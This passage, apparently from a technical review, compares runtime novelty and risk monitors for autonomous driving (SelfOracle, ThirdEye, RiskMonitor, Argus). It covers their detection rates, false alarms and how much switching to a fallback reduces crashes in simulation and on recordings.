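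Over 108 runs per method, 44% of missions succeeded without a monitor. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission faults, and the success rate stayed at 44%. The new monitor raised the rate to 73% and cut the share of runs that entered a restricted zone from 31% to 15%. In a smaller test of 36 runs per method, it raised the success rate of a learned driving policy from 28% to 75%.

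Extending the monitor's prediction from one step to four reduced fallback activations from about 17 to about five per run and raised the mission success rate from 52% to 72%. In runs without faults, the four-step monitor rejected 8% of acceptable commands.

Missions with the new monitor still failed in 30 runs. The fallback took over during each of these runs but could not rescue the mission, often because traffic was dense. In 24 of them, the car also broke a driving-safety limit, which the fallback was designed to prevent.

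## Do the alarms predict failures, and does switching prevent them?

A novelty alarm makes a vehicle safer only if the detector recognises unfamiliar input, its alarms come before driving failures, and switching to the fallback reduces harm.

Suppose a driving policy without a monitor would crash 100 times, 60 of them in unfamiliar scenes. A detector that flags 90% of unfamiliar scenes raises an alarm in 54 of those cases. If 40 of the alarms come early enough and the fallback prevents 30 of those crashes, the system prevents 30% of all crashes, even though the detector flags 90% of unfamiliar scenes. Any crashes caused by needless braking lower the 30% figure further.

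Many tests of novelty detectors address only the first claim. Amini and colleagues' test on night frames and Chen and colleagues' test on an indoor track, for example, did not count crashes. Richter and Roy's 50% speed gain measures the benefit of trusting the network in familiar places, not the crashes that switching prevents.

### SelfOracle

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* tests the second claim with an autoencoder monitor called SelfOracle. Three steering networks drove on three simulated tracks at up to 30 mph, completing two laps of each track in normal conditions and two in each of seven combinations of darkness, rain, snow and fog. The light and weather changed gradually over 60 seconds. The simulator recorded a failure whenever the car hit something or left the road.

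An alarm counted as correct only if it came more than four seconds before the failure, within a window about three seconds long. At 30 mph, a car covers about 54 metres in four seconds. It can stop in about 22 metres with a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², so a correct alarm left enough time for a simple fallback.

At the threshold that detected 77% of failures, the best version also raised 1,027 false alarms in the changed conditions, so only 28% of its alarms there preceded a failure. In normal driving, its false-alarm rate was 4.6%, not the 1% given in the paper's introduction. An hour contains 1,200 three-second windows, so that rate means about 55 false alarms an hour.

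SelfOracle still did much better than DeepRoad, an earlier method that compares each image's features with those of stored training images. DeepRoad detected 33% of the failures at a similar false-alarm rate. Another version of SelfOracle used a recurrent network to predict each frame from the frames before it. This version ranked dangerous windows about as well as the best version but detected only 10% of the failures, because its threshold was too high.

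The paper reports warnings up to six seconds ahead, and accuracy hardly fell as the required warning time grew. The researchers advise caution about this result because the rain or darkness built up steadily. If the rain is already heavy six seconds before a crash, the alarm may be responding to the rain rather than predicting that particular crash. A rain sensor and a light sensor might have predicted many of the same failures.

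All the scoring used recorded images, and no fallback took control. The test therefore provides evidence for the second claim, at least in bad weather and darkness, but none for the third.

### ThirdEye

Some of the same researchers later built a monitor that examines how the steering network uses the image. Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, start from an attention map, which records how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering angle. Such maps can change sharply between almost identical images, so ThirdEye averages the maps of 20 copies of the image with random noise added:

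*ĥ(x)* = (1/20) · Σ *h(x + noise)*

It then turns each map into a single score, which can be the map's average brightness, its average change since the previous frame, or the error of an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving. The autoencoder version resembles Chen and colleagues' saliency detector, but Stocco and colleagues tested whether the score predicted failures.

The comparison used 71 simulated laps with 349 failures. About a third of the failures happened in bad weather or darkness. The rest happened in sunshine, because a testing tool had deliberately introduced faults into the steering networks, such as wrong labels in the training data. The table compares SelfOracle with the ThirdEye version that measures change between frames. Both use the highest score in a one-second window, and the figures are averages over extreme conditions, milder weather and faulty networks.

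| Time before failure | ThirdEye: failures detected | ThirdEye: alarms correct | SelfOracle: failures detected | SelfOracle: alarms correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 100% | 45% | 96% | 35% |
| 2 seconds | 99% | 44% | 87% | 31% |
| 3 seconds | 98% | 44% | 75% | 27% |

ThirdEye's advantage was largest for the faulty networks, where it detected every failure and SelfOracle detected 74%. In milder weather SelfOracle detected more failures than ThirdEye, 98% against 96%, but raised more false alarms. In one example, a faulty network missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. ThirdEye's score jumped a few seconds before the car left the road, but SelfOracle's rose only afterwards, when the camera image looked unusual. Grewal and colleagues found the same weakness in an autoencoder they compared with ensembles.

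How the monitor combined frames mattered almost as much as which score it used. SelfOracle originally averaged its errors over each window of frames. When Stocco and colleagues used the highest error in the window instead, the share of failures it detected rose from 61% to 86%, and the share of its alarms that were correct rose from 18% to 31%.

More than half of ThirdEye's alarms were false, and in extreme conditions 70% were. Stocco and colleagues set the alarm thresholds to give a 5% false alarm rate in normal driving but do not report the rate they measured. They estimated the thresholds from only three normal laps, so the number of false alarms on other ordinary roads is unknown.

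### A 2026 audit on real recordings

SelfOracle and ThirdEye monitored small steering networks on simulated tracks. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested monitors for two larger models on recordings of real traffic: VAD, an end-to-end planner that outputs a path for the next three seconds, and LaneSegNet, which maps the surrounding lanes from seven cameras.

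For VAD, a frame counted as a failure if the planned path was on average more than two metres from the human driver's path, or if it led to a collision that the human's path avoided. Of the 5,119 frames, 1,606 (31%) were failures.

Advani and colleagues computed the novelty score with a Gaussian mixture rather than an autoencoder. They averaged VAD's internal image features over the whole view, reduced them to 128 numbers and fitted the mixture to the training frames. A frame counted as novel if its probability density under the mixture was low. They did the same with VAD's bird's-eye-view features, which represent the scene from above. The other monitors are small networks trained on frames labelled as failures or successes.

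| What the monitor receives | Trained on failures | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty of image features | no | 0.500 |
| Novelty of bird's-eye-view features | no | 0.526 |
| Vehicle state and route command | yes | 0.753 |
| Planned path and route command | yes | 0.815 |
| VAD's planning features | yes | 0.844 |
| Vehicle state, route command and planned path | yes | 0.900 |
| All three plus planning features | yes | 0.890 |

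The novelty of the image features predicted failure no better than guessing. The planning features predicted it well, but a monitor that used only the vehicle's motion, the route command (such as "turn left") and the planned path did better. Adding the planning features to that monitor did not reliably improve it. If the vehicle rejected the riskiest fifth of frames, the failure rate in the rest would fall from 31% to 20% using the planning features, and to 17% using the vehicle's motion, command and path.

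Novelty did better for LaneSegNet. A frame counted as a failure if its predicted lanes were, on average, more than half a metre from the true ones. The novelty of the bird's-eye-view features predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.729. A monitor trained on internal features reached 0.780, and one that received only the finished map reached 0.825. Frames that the novelty score flagged had an average lane error of 0.66 metres, compared with 0.47 metres for the others. The lane error leaves out lanes that the model missed entirely.

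The two models' results may differ partly because failure was defined differently for each. Lane errors depend largely on what the cameras record, whereas the distance from a human's path also depends on speed. After three seconds, VAD's planned position was more than a metre ahead of or behind the human's in 79% of the frames examined, but more than a metre to the side in only 32%. Driving a little slower than the human did is not necessarily dangerous. The scores were also calculated differently, with LaneSegNet's keeping four areas of the scene separate and VAD's averaging the whole scene.

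The test frames came from the same collections of recordings as the training frames, with little deliberate distribution shift, so a novelty detector had little to find. The score of 0.500 is good evidence that this kind of novelty doesn't explain VAD's everyday failures, but it is a poor guide to how the detector would respond to a snowstorm or a broken camera. The car also never followed the planned paths, so the test doesn't show which failures would have ended in a crash.

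### When a monitor detects turns instead of failures

A high AUROC can also be misleading. In another test, Advani and colleagues counted a frame as a failure if VAD's planned direction differed from the human's by more than 10 degrees. The route command alone predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.795, and the monitor that used the vehicle state, command and path reached 0.922. Such failures are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a monitor can score well just by detecting turns. Among frames with strongly curved paths, where most of the failures happen, every monitor performed close to chance.

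Suppose failures make up 20 of 900 straight frames and 50 of 100 turning frames. A monitor that scores every turning frame 1 and every straight frame 0 has an AUROC of about 0.83, although it can't distinguish turns that end in failure from turns that don't. A vehicle that used this signal to trigger its fallback would hand over control at every turn, and half of those handovers would be unnecessary.

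The same problem could affect novelty detectors tested in bad weather. If most failures happen in heavy rain, a detector that only recognises rain will score well. A better test would compare failures and successes in equally heavy rain.

A second possible problem is circularity, because the best monitor receives the planned path and most of the failure definitions measure how far that path is from the human driver's. Advani and colleagues therefore added two tests that use information the monitor did not have. For paths that came within one metre of another road user, the monitor scored 0.703 and VAD's planning features scored 0.705. For paths that touched the edge of the road when the human's did not, they scored 0.818 and 0.780. The monitors were much weaker at predicting near-collisions than at predicting disagreement with a human driver.

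### Braking when a collision looks likely

Sinha and colleagues provide direct evidence for the third claim with a simulated aircraft that braked when an autoencoder raised an alarm. However, the aircraft only had to stay near the centre of a runway. Several monitors from 2025 deal with other road users, but they mostly detect signs of a collision rather than novelty.

Advani and colleagues (2025) describe REDOUBT as a safety check for planned motion that looks for distribution shift in internal features and also measures the uncertainty of the output. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that REDOUBT assumes the true positions of objects and lanes are available, whereas a car on the road has to estimate them from its sensors.

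Xiong and colleagues' own system, RiskMonitor, adds a small network to an end-to-end planner without changing the planner. The network learns to predict whether the planned path will come within one metre of another road user in the next three seconds. One version uses only the planner's internal features, and a second also uses the predicted positions of other road users relative to the planned path.

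On recordings of real traffic, the second version reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.91 with four different planners. For one of them, UniAD, Monte Carlo dropout reached 0.64 and an ensemble of five reached 0.82. At one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor detected 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner, and at one every 30 seconds it detected 71% to 84%. Xiong and colleagues point out that their 50 minutes of test recordings are too short to measure a false-alarm rate low enough for practical use, such as one an hour.

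They then let RiskMonitor brake a simulated car driven by UniAD. The simulator, NeuroNCAP, creates camera images from real recordings and adds a road user on a collision course. The car drove 1,000 runs with each version. After an alarm, the car braked to a standstill and stayed there. For comparison, they tested a simple rule that braked when the planned path overlapped another road user's predicted position.

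| Other road user | Crashes without a monitor | RiskMonitor, features only | RiskMonitor, features and positions | Simple overlap rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stationary | 36.6% | 6.0% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Approaching from the side | 70.0% | 30.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |
| Approaching head-on | 85.2% | 43.6% | 55.6% | 81.6% |
| Average | 63.9% | 26.5% | 23.7% | 33.3% |

Braking triggered by the better version of RiskMonitor prevented about 63% of the crashes. The simple rule, which needs no training, achieved about three quarters of that improvement, but it hardly helped when the other vehicle approached head-on. Even if the alarm comes early in that situation, the other vehicle may still hit the stopped car.

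The test did not measure how often the car would stop needlessly, because every scenario was dangerous. A car that braked at the start of every run could have avoided all the crashes with stationary objects. The results show that braking on these alarms can prevent crashes, but not that the car could still complete an ordinary journey.

### Taking control and giving it back

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, tested a fallback that keeps driving. Their system, Argus, works as follows:

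1. The driving model plans a path.
2. Argus predicts the motion of the car and nearby road users over the next three seconds, using simple physical formulas. It enlarges the space around each vehicle to allow for errors.
3. It checks for a likely collision, a missed stop signal or a car that has stopped for no good reason.
4. If it repeatedly detects a danger in recent checks, a rule-based driver takes over. This driver can steer around stationary obstacles, and it sets its speed by the nearest hazards ahead.
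5. After 20 consecutive checks without danger, the driving model resumes.

Wang and colleagues combined Argus with three end-to-end models, TCP, UniAD and VAD, on 220 short and 20 long simulated routes full of hazards. They ran each test five times. The last column shows the results when Argus received the exact positions of other road users from the simulator instead of estimating them from camera images.

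| Model and routes | Collisions per km without Argus | With Argus | With Argus and exact positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCP, short | 8.23 | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| UniAD, short | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
| VAD, short | 10.67 | 5.16 | 4.14 |
| TCP, long | 4.64 | 3.01 | 1.65 |
| UniAD, long | 11.17 | 2.33 | 2.21 |
| VAD, long | 16.09 | 2.59 | 2.22 |

Argus roughly halved collisions on the short routes and reduced them by about two thirds on the long ones. It also more than doubled the share of short routes that the models completed on time without a violation, for example from 14% to 40% with UniAD. No model completed a long route without a violation, with or without Argus.

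Exact positions improved the results only modestly in most cases, so inaccurate perception can't explain most of the remaining collisions. Argus may have predicted other vehicles' movements wrongly, taken over too late or chosen a poor manoeuvre. Wang and colleagues' formal safety guarantee for Argus assumes accurate perception and accurate motion models. Even with exact positions, the cars on the short routes collided about four times per kilometre, so the guarantee did not hold in practice.

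The results are also hard to transfer to a real car because the fallback's speed formula uses a braking rate of 20 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres allow on a dry road. A real car would need more distance to slow down, so Argus would have to take over earlier, which would probably cause more false alarms.

Across the three models, Argus took over before 94% of violations, but 36% of its takeovers were unnecessary, meaning that no violation followed within three seconds. These figures presumably come from drives in which the fallback did not act, because a successful takeover would prevent the violation and so be counted as unnecessary.

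Wang and colleagues did not count needless stops, but a false alarm disrupts the drive less with Argus than with RiskMonitor, because Argus's fallback keeps driving while RiskMonitor brakes permanently. The cars also stalled less often with Argus and completed more of each route. On the short routes, UniAD covered 69% of the distance on average without Argus and 84% with it. The takeovers' benefits therefore outweighed any delays they caused on these routes, where danger was common. On quiet roads, Argus would prevent far fewer crashes for the same number of false alarms.

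In a smaller test on ten routes, the results depended on how many flagged checks Argus required before taking over. When it took over after a single flagged check, it caught every violation, but only 30% of its takeovers were necessary and UniAD succeeded on 30% of the routes. When it waited for four flagged checks out of five, it still caught every violation, two thirds of its takeovers were necessary, and UniAD's success rate rose to 60%. When it waited for eight out of ten, it missed half the violations and UniAD's success rate fell to 20%. Wang and colleagues had tuned the four-out-of-five setting on a small sample from the same benchmark, so it may work less well elsewhere.

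Argus responds only to collisions, missed stop signals and stalling. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover sensor faults. A blurred camera could hide a pedestrian from both the driving model and Argus, which normally relies on the same camera images. A novelty detector might recognise the blur, but Yamaç and colleagues found that reconstruction error can fall when an image loses detail.
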